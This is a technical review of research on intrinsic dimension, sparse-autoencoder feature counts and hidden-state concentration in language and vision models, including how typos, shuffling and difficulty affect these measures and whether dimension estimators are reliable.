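At layer 9, L0 rose each time the text was shuffled more finely, reaching more than twice its value for normal text. The words stayed the same, so vocabulary cannot explain the rise. L0 barely changed in the first three layers, perhaps because they mostly represent individual words. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues place the effect in the middle layers, but layer 9 is three-quarters of the way through the network, and the largest proportional rise was at layer 11.

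Shuffling also raises prompt-level ID but lowers corpus-level ID, so the L0 result agrees with only one of the two.

For images, the researchers used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They cut each picture into squares and shuffled them. With the smallest squares, 28 pixels wide, L0 at layer 6 of 12 rose from 966 to 1,004, or about 4%. L0 changed by less than 1% at every other layer.

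The SAE used almost 1,000 features for each CLIP hidden state. Those hidden states have 768 coordinates, so at most 768 directions can be independent, and at least 200 of the features were redundant. The image result is small, and it is also weak evidence about dimension because the feature counts cannot be numbers of independent directions.

### Predicting unfaithful summaries

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues suggest that a model given unclear input activates concepts that the input does not contain, and that these concepts lead it to make things up. To test whether such concepts are linked to errors, they had Gemma 2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful to the article) to 1 (unfaithful).

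They then tried to predict the scores from the SAE features active on the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They recorded the highest strength of each of 16,384 features on any token, then used partial least squares, a linear method, to condense these values into four combinations and predict the score from them. Of the five layers tested, layer 11 gave the best predictions, with an R² of 0.271 on held-out articles. Predictions from this layer also placed 73% of summaries on the correct side of the median score. Predictions from layer 18 were no better than chance.

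Next, the researchers set the ten most influential features at layer 11 to zero while the model read the article. Among the 252 summaries with the worst scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. One original summary included an invented completion date for a review of older people's care in Wales, which was missing from the new version. Because the researchers chose the worst summaries, almost any disturbance to the model might have improved the average. Setting ten random features to zero would have given a baseline.

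These predictions depend on which features are active and how strongly, so they could work equally well if every article had the same number of active features (L0). In a smaller experiment with CLIP, L0 at layer 6 predicted whether the model would mislabel an ordinary photograph, with a modest AUROC of 0.65.

### Typos in a model that had seen none

Shuffled text is an extreme case, and nobody can be sure what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web. To address this, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained their own model, with 25 million parameters and 8 layers, only on TinyStories, a collection of simple GPT-4-written stories that should contain no typos.

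The model read one character at a time, so a typo did not change the number of tokens. The researchers added one typo each to a chosen share of the words by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or changing the capitalisation. At layer 6, the number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of words with typos. When every word had a typo, the model's hidden states activated nearly 30% more features than they did for the clean text.

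This 30% is not directly comparable with the doubling in Pythia, because the typo experiment counted the *distinct* features active anywhere in a text, whereas the shuffling experiment averaged L0 over tokens. A distinct count can rise even if no token activates more features than before. For example, if a story mentions a dog ten times, the ten copies of "dog" probably share many features, but ten different misspellings may share fewer. Giving every copy of a word the same misspelling, as Pedashenko and colleagues did, would help to separate this effect from a rise at each token.

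### Typos and exam accuracy

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues also added typos to the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. With typos in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features at layer 19 rose with the number of typos.

They repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid questions that models may have seen in training. Even with typos in 75% of the words, accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, and the number of active features rose by up to 10.2%. Accuracy may have fallen further on the original exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%, because Llama had memorised some of its questions and the typos disrupted its recall. If so, part of that larger drop has little to do with understanding misspelt text.

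Typos raise the feature count and lower accuracy, but either effect could occur without the other. A better test would be to hold the number of typos fixed and check whether Llama more often fails the questions that gain the most features. Tokenisation also complicates the count for Llama, though not for the character-level model. Llama reads pieces of words, so a typo can split one token into several, and a longer sequence has more chances to activate different features.

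### A score for features and reconstruction error

An unusual hidden state may need many features, or the SAE may rebuild it badly whatever features it uses. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues combine the two signs in what they call an energy score:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{z}\rVert_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by $s$, the median error on the SAE's training set. The second adds up the feature strengths $z_i$, giving more weight to rare features. Here $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature of strength 1 adds 4.6 if it is active on 1% of examples, 2.2 if it is active on 10%, and nothing if it is active on half. One strong, rare feature can therefore add more than several weak, common ones, so the second term doesn't simply count active features.

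In the small model, the average score was 528 for clean stories, 569 for the same stories with typos in half the words, and 600 for Shakespeare. As written, the formula's first term should be about 1 for a typical training example. Scores in the hundreds would come almost entirely from the second term, unless the researchers calculated the two errors on different scales. This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise comes from extra or rarer features and how much from poor reconstruction.

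The score is nevertheless good at telling clean stories from misspelt ones. These are the AUROC values for the small model:

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.82 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state lies from the average, relative to the normal spread in each direction. It uses no learned features, yet it detected typos nearly as well as the energy score. Much of the evidence of a typo is therefore in the position of the hidden states, which a detector can use without counting directions. The energy score's correlation with entropy was only 0.09 at the lower typo rate and 0.43 at the higher one, which supports treating unfamiliarity and predictive entropy as separate kinds of uncertainty.

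### Richer activity or a poor fit?

The SAEs for Pythia and the small model were trained only on ordinary text. If shuffling or a typo pushes a hidden state in a direction for which the SAE has no feature, the SAE has to approximate that direction with several other features. L0 then rises even though the hidden state has moved in only one new direction. A longer hidden state pointing in the same direction can also activate more features, because a feature becomes active when its score passes a fixed threshold. Scaling every hidden state by the same factor would not change ID.

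In work on image models, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) warn in *Sparsity as a Key* that an SAE trained with a penalty on total activation strength might respond to an unfamiliar input with weak activity in many features. They instead used a top-k SAE, which keeps only the $k$ strongest features, so its L0 cannot rise above $k$. Unfamiliar images still activated the main features of the class they most resembled, but more weakly and more evenly than familiar images did. An SAE's activations can therefore differ on unfamiliar inputs even when the number of active features does not increase.

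Shuffled text is full of unusual combinations of familiar concepts, which may also cause an SAE to activate extra features by mistake. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that when a model represents more concepts than its hidden states have coordinates, recovering those concepts takes a more complex calculation than a linear readout.

Several results in the two papers by Suresh and colleagues bear on the choice between richer activity and a poor fit:

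- **Reconstruction error rises with typos.** If the model were only using more of the directions that the SAE already knows, the SAE should rebuild its hidden states about as well as before. The higher error means that at least some of the change lies outside what the SAE has learned.
- **New SAEs give nearly the same energy scores.** Suresh, Stanley and colleagues trained three more from different random starting points. This rules out a quirk of one SAE, but all of them learned from the same clean stories and could share the same blind spots.
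- **The rise also appears in Llama.** Its SAE learned from a million conversations between people and chatbots, which presumably contain plenty of typos. Unfamiliarity with typos is a less likely explanation there, though exam questions with most words misspelt are still unusual.
- **SAEs trained on noise find real concepts.** Suresh, Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's hidden states for images of pure random noise, then showed CLIP 50,000 photographs. Many of the features responded to one kind of thing, such as furry dogs, cheeseburgers or bookshelves. Adding some of them to the hidden states of unrelated pictures changed CLIP's label to match.

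The noise experiment is the best evidence that the model itself contributes something. These SAEs had never received a hidden state from a photograph, so the dogs and bookshelves must come from directions that CLIP uses even for noise. But the experiment does not show that noise activates *more* directions than photographs do. Two SAEs trained on noise from different starting points shared only 14% of their features at layers 5 and 6, compared with 35% in the first three layers. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that the model explores many concepts in its middle layers. It could equally mean that SAEs are less reliable in those layers, which include layer 6, where scrambling raised L0 the most.

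Changing the features does change the model's behaviour. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that successful jailbreak prompts produced feature strengths closer to the average for prompts Llama had refused. The jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on MMLU. However, moving hidden states closer to those of refused prompts should train a model to refuse whether or not the extra features had caused the jailbreaks to succeed.

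They used the same method to help Llama answer questions about error-filled speech transcripts, by moving the transcripts' features closer to those of the clean text. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3% on the transcripts, but it also rose from 60.0% to 67.9% on the clean text, so most of the gain was not specific to corrupted input.

On this evidence, a high feature count is a fairly good sign that an input is unfamiliar, but it doesn't reliably show that the model represents the input in more directions. Training a new SAE on equal amounts of normal and shuffled text would help test whether it does. If the difference in L0 disappeared, that would suggest it came mainly from the original SAE's training data.

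### Uncertain tokens in mathematics and code

In *Lingtai*, Chen (2026) measured how similar each token's hidden state is to those for a fixed list of named concepts, 161 for code and 1,552 for mathematics. Each name is a short string of related terms, such as "hours hour minutes". The participation ratio of the similarities gives an effective number of concepts for that token. The study used neither SAEs nor corrupted inputs.

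At first this number was uninformative, because every hidden state was about equally similar to every concept. In one set of coding problems, it was 160.1 out of 161 for tokens with high predictive entropy and 160.4 for the rest. Chen therefore subtracted each token's average similarity and applied the participation ratio to the squares of what remained. Within each problem, the study compared the half of the tokens with the highest entropy with the other half:

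| Problems | Model | Problems in which participation was higher at high-entropy tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Phi-2 | 49 of 50 |
| MBPP (code) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42% |
| HumanEval (code) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 26% |

The average difference was compatible with zero for MBPP and negative for HumanEval, where uncertain tokens involved fewer concepts. The mathematics and coding tests used different models and lists of concepts, and any of these differences could have reversed the result. Chen describes the analysis as exploratory.

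A separate test found no stable link between correct answers and the variance of a token's similarities across the concepts. The test used this variance to predict which of 163 programs written by OpenCoder 1.5B would fail. The AUROC was 0.62 at the end of the prompt, while prompt length alone gave 0.64. The AUROC was 0.49 where a failing program first departed from the reference solution.

The same variance was more consistently related to entropy. It was higher at high-entropy tokens in all 50 problems of each set in the table, including the coding problems in which participation fell. A higher variance does not imply more directions, because a token's similarities can vary more when it is unusually close to a few concepts. The relation also held without named concepts. On HumanEval, the rank correlation with entropy was 0.30 for the variance across concepts and 0.38 for the variance across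 the hidden state's 3,584 coordinates.

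## Harder questions give more concentrated final states

When a question is harder or stranger, a few large coordinates tend to dominate the hidden state from which a model predicts its answer. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found this in Qwen and Llama models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis that uncertain inputs have higher intrinsic dimension (ID), because ID describes a cloud of vectors rather than a single one.

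### Concentration within one vector

Jin and colleagues use the last token's hidden state at the final layer, before the model writes any of its answer. Their main measure, Top-k Energy, is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from its largest coordinates. If $\mathbf{h}$ has $d$ coordinates, and $L$ is the set of the largest $k\%$ of them by absolute value, then

$$\text{Top-}k\%\text{ Energy} = \frac{\sum_{i\in L} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}.$$

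They also compute an "effective rank" for each vector:

$$\frac{1}{d}\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i\log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}.$$

The effective rank used to detect wrong answers comes from the singular values of a set of vectors. This one comes from a single vector's coordinates, so "single-vector effective rank" is a clearer name. It is 1 when all the coordinates are equally large and close to 0 when one coordinate dominates a long vector. Here are three vectors with ten coordinates each:

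| Coordinates | Top-10% Energy | Single-vector effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 1s | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| One 3 and nine 1s | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| One 3 and nine 0s | 1.00 | 0.1 |

For comparison, a long vector of random numbers from a normal distribution has a Top-5% Energy of about 0.28, a Top-10% Energy of about 0.44 and a single-vector effective rank of about 0.48.

Neither measure counts the directions along which a cloud of points varies, and neither does the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In a thousand identical copies of the first vector, each copy is spread as evenly as possible across its coordinates, but the ID of the set is zero. Both measures also depend on the choice of coordinate axes, which does not affect the distances between points.

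### Four ways to make a question harder

MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems in five difficulty levels, from basic arithmetic to competition problems. In Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average Top-10% Energy rose with each level. In Qwen, this average had a correlation of −0.915 with accuracy. Accuracy also had a correlation of 0.897 with the average absolute value of the coordinates, which falls as a vector of fixed length becomes more concentrated.

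These correlations appear to be computed from the averages for the five difficulty levels, not from the 500 individual problems. Any two quantities that change steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly across five averages. With so few points, even a correlation of −0.915 has a p-value of about 0.03.

In another test, Jin and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, and raised the number of options from 10 to 15 and then 20. They made the new options by altering existing wrong ones, for example by changing a sign or a unit. In Qwen2.5 3B, the final states became more concentrated with each increase in nearly every subject, on all five measures they used.

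They also gave models a passage that was either true or false. One true passage said that an equation shows the equality of two expressions, and the false version replaced "two" with "9". In Qwen2.5 3B, false passages raised Top-10% Energy by 0.0102 and Top-5% Energy by 0.0114. These differences were statistically significant (p < 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but small, at about one percentage point of the vector's energy. The change was in the same direction in larger Qwen models and Llama 3.1 70B.

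The last test used LongReason, which places the same question in backgrounds of about 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. Much of the background is irrelevant to the question. Longer backgrounds gave more concentrated final states in Qwen2.5 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B.

A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B changed only the text before a simple question about fruit, "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are":

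| Text before the question | Top-5% Energy | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|
| "On the inside, bananas are white." | 0.572 | 0.672 |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| "On the inside, bananas are green." | 0.598 | 0.694 |
| "Promotion" | 0.760 | 0.820 |

The false sentence about bananas had a small effect, and the stray word had a large one. The question is equally easy to answer in all four cases, so this experiment varies how odd the prompt is more than how difficult the task is.

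### Single questions and earlier layers

The relation is much weaker for individual questions, so one problem's final state is a poor guide to its difficulty. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that changes in sparsity can be weak or noisy for single examples. On DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with difficulty ratings, they found that the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.27 in Qwen2.5 1.5B. Difficulty therefore accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in Top-10% Energy. Its correlation with single-vector effective rank was about −0.13 in both models.

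Jin and colleagues nevertheless used Top-k Energy to choose worked examples for a prompt. Their method finds examples similar in meaning to a new problem, then keeps those with a similar Top-k Energy. With these examples, Qwen2.5 7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500, against 75.2% with Auto-CoT, an existing method. That seven-problem difference could easily be chance. Matching examples by length instead would show whether Top-k Energy adds anything beyond length.

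The effect also appears mostly at the end of the network. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlations were reversed, and harder problems had slightly less concentrated states (−0.09 for Top-10% Energy). In the long-context test, the final layer changed sharply as the background grew, while the middle layers hardly changed. Corpus-level ID usually peaks in the middle layers, so the two lines of research mostly concern different parts of the network.

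The last layer may stand out partly because of a final normalisation step, which multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. In the Hugging Face software, the last hidden state of a Llama or Qwen model has normally passed through this step, while the hidden states from earlier layers have not. A large factor can make one coordinate dominate the vector, so measuring the last layer before this step would help to separate the step's effect from that of the layer itself.

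### Length, answer words and a few large coordinates

Difficulty and prompt length rise together in several of these tests. Longer backgrounds and extra options add text, and competition problems may take longer to state than arithmetic problems. But length cannot explain every result. Changing "white" to "green" raised Top-10% Energy without lengthening the sentence, and the shortest mango prompt, with the single word "Promotion", had by far the most concentrated state.

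The expected answer is a more serious problem, because the model uses the last token's final state mainly to predict the next token. Adding options to an exam question introduces new answer letters, from K to T. In the test with true and false passages, the example prompt asks the model to judge whether the knowledge is correct and reply "True" or "False". The right reply would then differ between the two groups, so the difference in concentration could come from the reply words and have little to do with conflict. The mango question avoids this problem because its right answer is always "orange", though the model may still tend to repeat "green" or "Promotion".

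For the mathematics problems, the next token is probably the first word of a worked solution, so the hidden state may reflect how the model usually opens such solutions more than how hard the problem is. Comparing only questions with the same predicted next token would remove much of this variation. Another useful check would be whether Top-k Energy predicts difficulty better than the predictive entropy at that token.

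A few very large coordinates may produce most of the effect. In the mango experiment, the largest 5% of coordinates held 57% of the energy after the sentence about white bananas, about twice the share in a random vector. The next 5% held only 10% of it. A vector would have nearly the same shares if a handful of coordinates held about 41% of the energy and the rest was spread as evenly as in a random vector. For "Promotion", the same calculation puts about 67% in the handful and also fits both measurements.

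This calculation is an inference from averages, but it suggests that a few coordinates grow relative to the others, while the rest stay as evenly spread as before. If so, describing the change as a move into a smaller subspace would be misleading. Jin and colleagues could test this by removing the ten largest coordinates from every vector and repeating the comparison.

It would also make the result easier to reconcile with Suresh and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar inputs activate more features in an SAE. A feature's direction can involve many coordinates, so describing a vector dominated by a few coordinates may still take many features.

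### A model trained on artificial facts

To study where the pattern comes from, Jin and colleagues trained four language models, with 20 million to 1.34 billion parameters, from scratch on an artificial knowledge graph, a network of facts about invented entities. A line such as "Q12 P3 Q7" means that relation P3 links entity Q12 to entity Q7. Some facts follow from others by rules, just as a person's mother's brother is their uncle. The models learned to predict these facts one character at a time.

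Jin and colleagues then tested three sets of facts: some from the training data, new ones that follow from rules of at least three steps, and new ones that follow from rules of one or two steps. These are the results for the largest model:

| Facts | Accuracy, step 1,500 | Accuracy, step 2,500 | Top-5% Energy, step 1,500 | Top-5% Energy, step 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From training | 78% | 81% | 30.3% | 29.6% |
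| New, longer rules | 57% | 63% | 30.5% | 29.8% |
| New, shorter rules | 37% | 38% | 30.8% | 30.1% |

Harder facts had more concentrated states, but the difference was only about half a percentage point. Surprisingly, the facts with shorter rules were the hardest. Short rules are easier to satisfy than long ones, so several entities often fit the same query.

The hardest set is therefore ambiguous as well as unfamiliar. Results from the smaller models are some evidence that ambiguity matters more. In all three, the ambiguous facts had the highest Top-10% Energy, while new facts with longer rules had about the same value as facts from training, or slightly less. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, both sets of new facts should have had higher values than facts from training.

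Concentration also changed during training. In the largest model, the average Top-5% Energy for a fixed set of training facts rose from 0.275 at the start to about 0.318 after 1,300 steps, as accuracy climbed above 60%. It then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000, when accuracy was about 75%.

Jin and colleagues explain this by dividing learning into two phases. The model first relies on a few coordinates while it learns the basic structure of the task, then spreads familiar patterns over more coordinates as it learns them better. On this account, a trained model's states are dense for familiar inputs but stay sparse for unfamiliar inputs, for which the second phase is incomplete.

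Two of the measurements fit this account poorly. First, the hidden states were as evenly spread before training, when every fact was unfamiliar, as they were at the end, so sparsity is not the default for inputs that a network has never learned. Second, between steps 1,500 and 2,500, the hidden states spread out as much for the ambiguous new facts as for facts from training. Top-5% Energy fell by about 0.7 percentage points for both, although accuracy on the new facts hardly improved.

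### What the theorem proves

Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation of the two phases. It describes how training changes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ of each of $n$ training examples:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{h}_i}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}K_{ik}\,\mathbf{g}_k - \lambda\,\mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{r}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{g}_k$ is the direction in which example $k$'s loss rises fastest, and $K_{ik}$ measures how much learning from example $k$ affects example $i$. The term $-\lambda\mathbf{h}_i$ comes from weight decay, which shrinks a network's parameters during training, and $\mathbf{r}_i$ covers everything else. The equation is exact for a fixed network with a trainable linear layer on top, but it is an assumption for a full language model.

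The theorem is about the average absolute size of the coordinates over all training examples. Early in training, weight decay lowers this average while it is above a certain threshold. Later, the average rises whenever some examples remain hard and their training updates enlarge the already active coordinates, provided several other conditions hold.

Both statements follow from their assumptions, but neither establishes the proposed mechanism. The average size measures concentration only if the vector's length is fixed. The weight-decay term shrinks every coordinate by the same proportion, which lowers the average size but leaves Top-k Energy unchanged. Jin and colleagues also trained their toy models without weight decay, so it cannot have caused the early rise in Top-k Energy that the theorem is meant to explain.

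The later rise depends on very demanding conditions. With 1,000 training examples, the model must give the right answer a probability above 99.9999% on every example outside the hard group. The theorem does not show that a real network ever meets these conditions. It also does not compare familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the later rise in it comes from examples that are still hard, not from those the model has mastered.

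### Dimension across layers on multiple-choice questions

Measuring a cloud of hidden states would test the original hypothesis more directly. Li (2026), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, ranked texts by difficulty using a measure of how widely hidden states are spread. Adding a training objective that pushed the states apart also improved perplexity, so a wider spread seems to accompany better prediction. However, points can move apart along the directions they already occupy, so a wider spread doesn't necessarily mean a higher ID.

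Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured ID in 28 open models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions about topics such as science, news and film reviews. Each set has between 872 and 7,600 questions, and each question contributes one point, the activation at its last token. They used the MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE estimators, but mainly report the GRIDE estimates, which are based on the 20th and 40th neighbours.

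They estimated the ID of the hidden states at each layer and, separately, the ID of the output that each layer's feed-forward block adds to them. In most models, the ID of these outputs rose, peaked around the middle of the network and then fell. The ID of the hidden states changed more smoothly.

To find where a model settles on an answer, Joshi and colleagues applied its output matrix to the hidden states of every layer, which gives the answer the model would choose if it stopped at that layer. Accuracy usually jumped just after the peak in ID. The peak was clear only where a model answered well above chance. They suggest that the fall in ID after the peak marks the onset of confident predictions, but stress that the evidence is correlational.

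The jump may also come later than the decision itself, because an earlier layer could already represent the answer in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. The tuned lens, which adjusts each layer's hidden states before decoding them, would help to check this. When larger Pythia models solved simple arithmetic problems, accuracy began to rise just after the ID of the hidden states reached a low point, so the rise does not always follow a peak.

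Joshi and colleagues also compared models by the ID of their last layer's feed-forward outputs. More accurate models tended to have a lower ID, but the correlation varied greatly between question sets. These are six of them:

| Question set | Six Llama models | All models above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | −0.72 | −0.66 |
| COLD (everyday causes and effects) | −0.20 | −0.75 |
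| COPA (causes and effects) | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | −0.31 | 0.04 |
| MMLU, social sciences | −0.08 | 0.25 |

Joshi and colleagues call ID a very weak proxy for accuracy and say the correlation disappears in the larger group of models. It disappeared for all four MMLU sets and COPA but remained strong for the film reviews and COLD. The Llama column also covers only six models, so even a correlation of −0.72 could be chance (p ≈ 0.11).

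Training a model to follow instructions may explain part of the link. On film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, the standard version of Llama 3 8B had an ID of 18.6 and an accuracy of 59%, while the instruction-tuned version had an ID of 9.4 and an accuracy of 78%. On the science and mathematics questions, tuning lowered the ID from 14.8 to 12.7, but accuracy stayed at about 50%.

Adding solved examples to the prompt also tended to lower the ID of the last layer's feed-forward outputs. Janapati and Ji had found that examples raised the ID of hidden states when averaged over all layers. Both results could be true if examples raise the ID in the middle of the network and lower it at the end. The two studies also measured different vectors.

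The correlations between ID and accuracy compare models on the same questions, so they do not show whether harder questions have a higher or lower ID within one model. Jin and colleagues already have final states for the same exam questions with 10, 15 and 20 options, so they could help answer this by estimating the ID of each set at the same neighbourhood scale. If the ID rose while each state became more concentrated, the two measures would give conflicting results for the same inputs.

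## Whether the estimators measure dimension at all

Most of the studies so far treat a rise or fall in an estimate as a change in intrinsic dimension (ID), but Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the usual estimates do not track ID, even in relative terms. They prove that the layers of most neural networks cannot raise the dimension of the data that passes through them, yet the estimates rise in the early layers. The proof is sound, but it does not cover the sets of last-token hidden states that most of this research measures.

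### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

The proof concerns pointwise dimension, the quantity that the MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all aim to estimate. Draw a ball of radius $r$ around a point $x$, and let $\mu(B(x,r))$ be the probability that a random data point falls inside it. Pointwise dimension is the rate at which this probability falls as the ball shrinks to nothing:

$$d(x) = \lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

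On a flat sheet, halving a small radius divides the probability by four, so the dimension is 2.

A map is Lipschitz if it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. Suppose that factor is 3 for a particular layer. Every point within 0.1 of $x$ then lands within 0.3 of $x$'s output, so the ball of radius 0.3 around the output holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius 0.1 around $x$. The same is true for every smaller radius, and the factor of 3 makes no difference in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero. The probability therefore cannot fall faster around the output than around $x$, so the dimension cannot be higher at the output, though it can be lower, for example if the layer flattens a sheet into a line.

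Schulte and Rügamer point out that nearly every part of a network is Lipschitz, including linear layers, ReLU, softmax and normalisation. Attention, which lets one token's hidden state take in information from others, is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but not if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A chain of Lipschitz maps is also Lipschitz, so dimension should stay the same or fall from each layer to the next.

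Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the last-token activations. The estimates rose in the early layers of all three models, as in earlier studies. TwoNN estimates also rose in image networks, even among pictures from a single category, so mixing categories does not explain the rise.

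### Last tokens take in other tokens

In a convolutional image network, the activations at one layer completely determine those at the next, so the theorem applies and the contradiction is real. This isn't true of the last tokens of a set of texts, because each token's hidden state at the next layer also depends on the other tokens in its text.

Suppose that every text has two tokens. The first token's vector varies along a line, and the last token's vector is always the same. If a layer adds the first vector to the last, the cloud of last tokens goes from a point to a line, and its dimension rises from 0 to 1. The layer is still Lipschitz, and the two vectors taken together have dimension 1 both before and after it, consistent with the theorem.

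Similarly, in Llama, ten thousand passages that end in "the" have identical last-token vectors before the first layer and different ones after it. The theorem does apply to all of a text's hidden states together, which is 81,920 coordinates for a 20-token passage. The dimension of that larger cloud cannot rise, and it is an upper bound on the dimension of the last-token cloud at every layer. Within that bound, the last-token cloud can gain dimensions as attention brings in information from the rest of the text. Prompt-level clouds have the same problem, because each token's next hidden state depends on a different set of earlier tokens.

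The appendix by Schulte and Rügamer does not address this. It discusses attention only to establish when attention is Lipschitz. In the main text, they cite the last hidden state's dependence on all earlier positions as a reason to measure it. The gap also affects their tests on vision transformers, where they measured a special summary token. That token normally starts as the same vector for every image, so its cloud has dimension 0 at first and must gain dimensions for the network to be useful.

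### Why the exact dimension is zero

Schulte and Rügamer's second result does apply to language models. A model has a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many texts of any given length, and each text produces one hidden state per token and layer. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ passages of 20 tokens, but their hidden states are still separate points. A small enough ball around one of them contains no others, so the probability inside it stops falling as the ball shrinks, and the pointwise dimension is zero. The result also holds for the set of all texts of any finite length.

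This makes the first result largely irrelevant to language models. If the exact dimension is zero at every layer, it never rises, and it can't differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs or between certain and uncertain ones. An ID of 10 or 40 can only describe the cloud at a distance scale larger than the gaps between points.

Binnie and colleagues argue that, for any kind of data, ID is a property of the underlying set the data come from, not of the finite dataset itself. For many physical measurements, that set is plausibly continuous. Schulte and Rügamer say the same of images, because light varies smoothly even though a camera records it in steps. For text, a continuous underlying set is an idealisation.

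The estimate can still be useful. A ribbon 10 units long and 0.001 wide has an exact dimension of 2, but if it is covered in points about 0.1 apart, a neighbour-based estimator would return about 1, because the width is negligible at that distance. If a layer stretches the width 10,000 times, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2. The exact dimension is still 2, but the points now vary noticeably in two directions instead of one. An estimate that rises between layers can therefore correctly describe the cloud at a finite scale, even where the theorem applies.

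### How far the estimates fall short

Schulte and Rügamer measured how far neighbour-based estimators underestimate high dimensions by applying TwoNN and the MLE to points sampled uniformly from balls of known dimension. They used 20 samples of 5,000 points for each dimension. The underestimate grew sharply with the true dimension. Adding unused coordinates to a 50-dimensional ball hardly changed the estimates, so the true dimension, not the ambient one, causes the underestimate.

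An approximate calculation for the same set-up gives an idea of the size of the error. With 20 neighbours, the MLE should return:

| True dimension | Approximate MLE estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 190 |
| 4,096 | 390 |

The error arises because 5,000 points are far too few to fill such a ball. Even a point's nearest neighbours are nearly as far away as the rest of the cloud, so a sphere around the point that reaches them extends well beyond the cloud's edge. The number of neighbours then grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes.

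By the same calculation, an estimate of 40 would correspond to a true dimension of around 65. The estimates in this example still increase with the true dimension, so a comparison between two clouds could correctly identify which has the higher dimension while understating the difference. Such a comparison requires the clouds to have similar shapes and equal numbers of points, which is hard to guarantee for hidden states.

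One remedy is to simulate point clouds of every candidate dimension and choose the dimension whose cloud best matches the data. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) tested an estimator of this kind, DANCo, on 24 artificial shapes. Its average error was 6%, compared with 11% for TwoNN, 19% for the MLE and 20% for ESS.

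But the choice of what to match can affect the estimate more than the correction itself. DANCo compares the distances to a point's neighbours, and the angles between them, with those in evenly filled balls. Huang and colleagues generated a 70-dimensional cloud in which some vectors were much longer than others, and DANCo gave an estimate of 23. After they divided out the differences in length, it gave 72. A version that ignored the average angle gave 67 without that adjustment. Two versions that differed only in how they treated this angle also disagreed on the same activations from four image networks. At the layers where the estimates peaked, one gave 17 to 37 and the other gave 115 to 248.

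Hidden states in language models also vary in length. If they vary more for unfamiliar text than familiar text, an estimator that depends on angles could give different dimensions for the two even when only the lengths differ. More generally, Tempczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, found that accuracy on simple shapes does not carry over to other kinds of data.

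### Token embeddings are not a smooth surface

Even at a finite scale, anyone who reports a single ID assumes that the cloud has about the same dimension everywhere. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang tested this for input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a growing radius of it. On a smooth surface, a plot of the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of the radius is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. They rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed more than chance would explain.

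| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens at which they rejected a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

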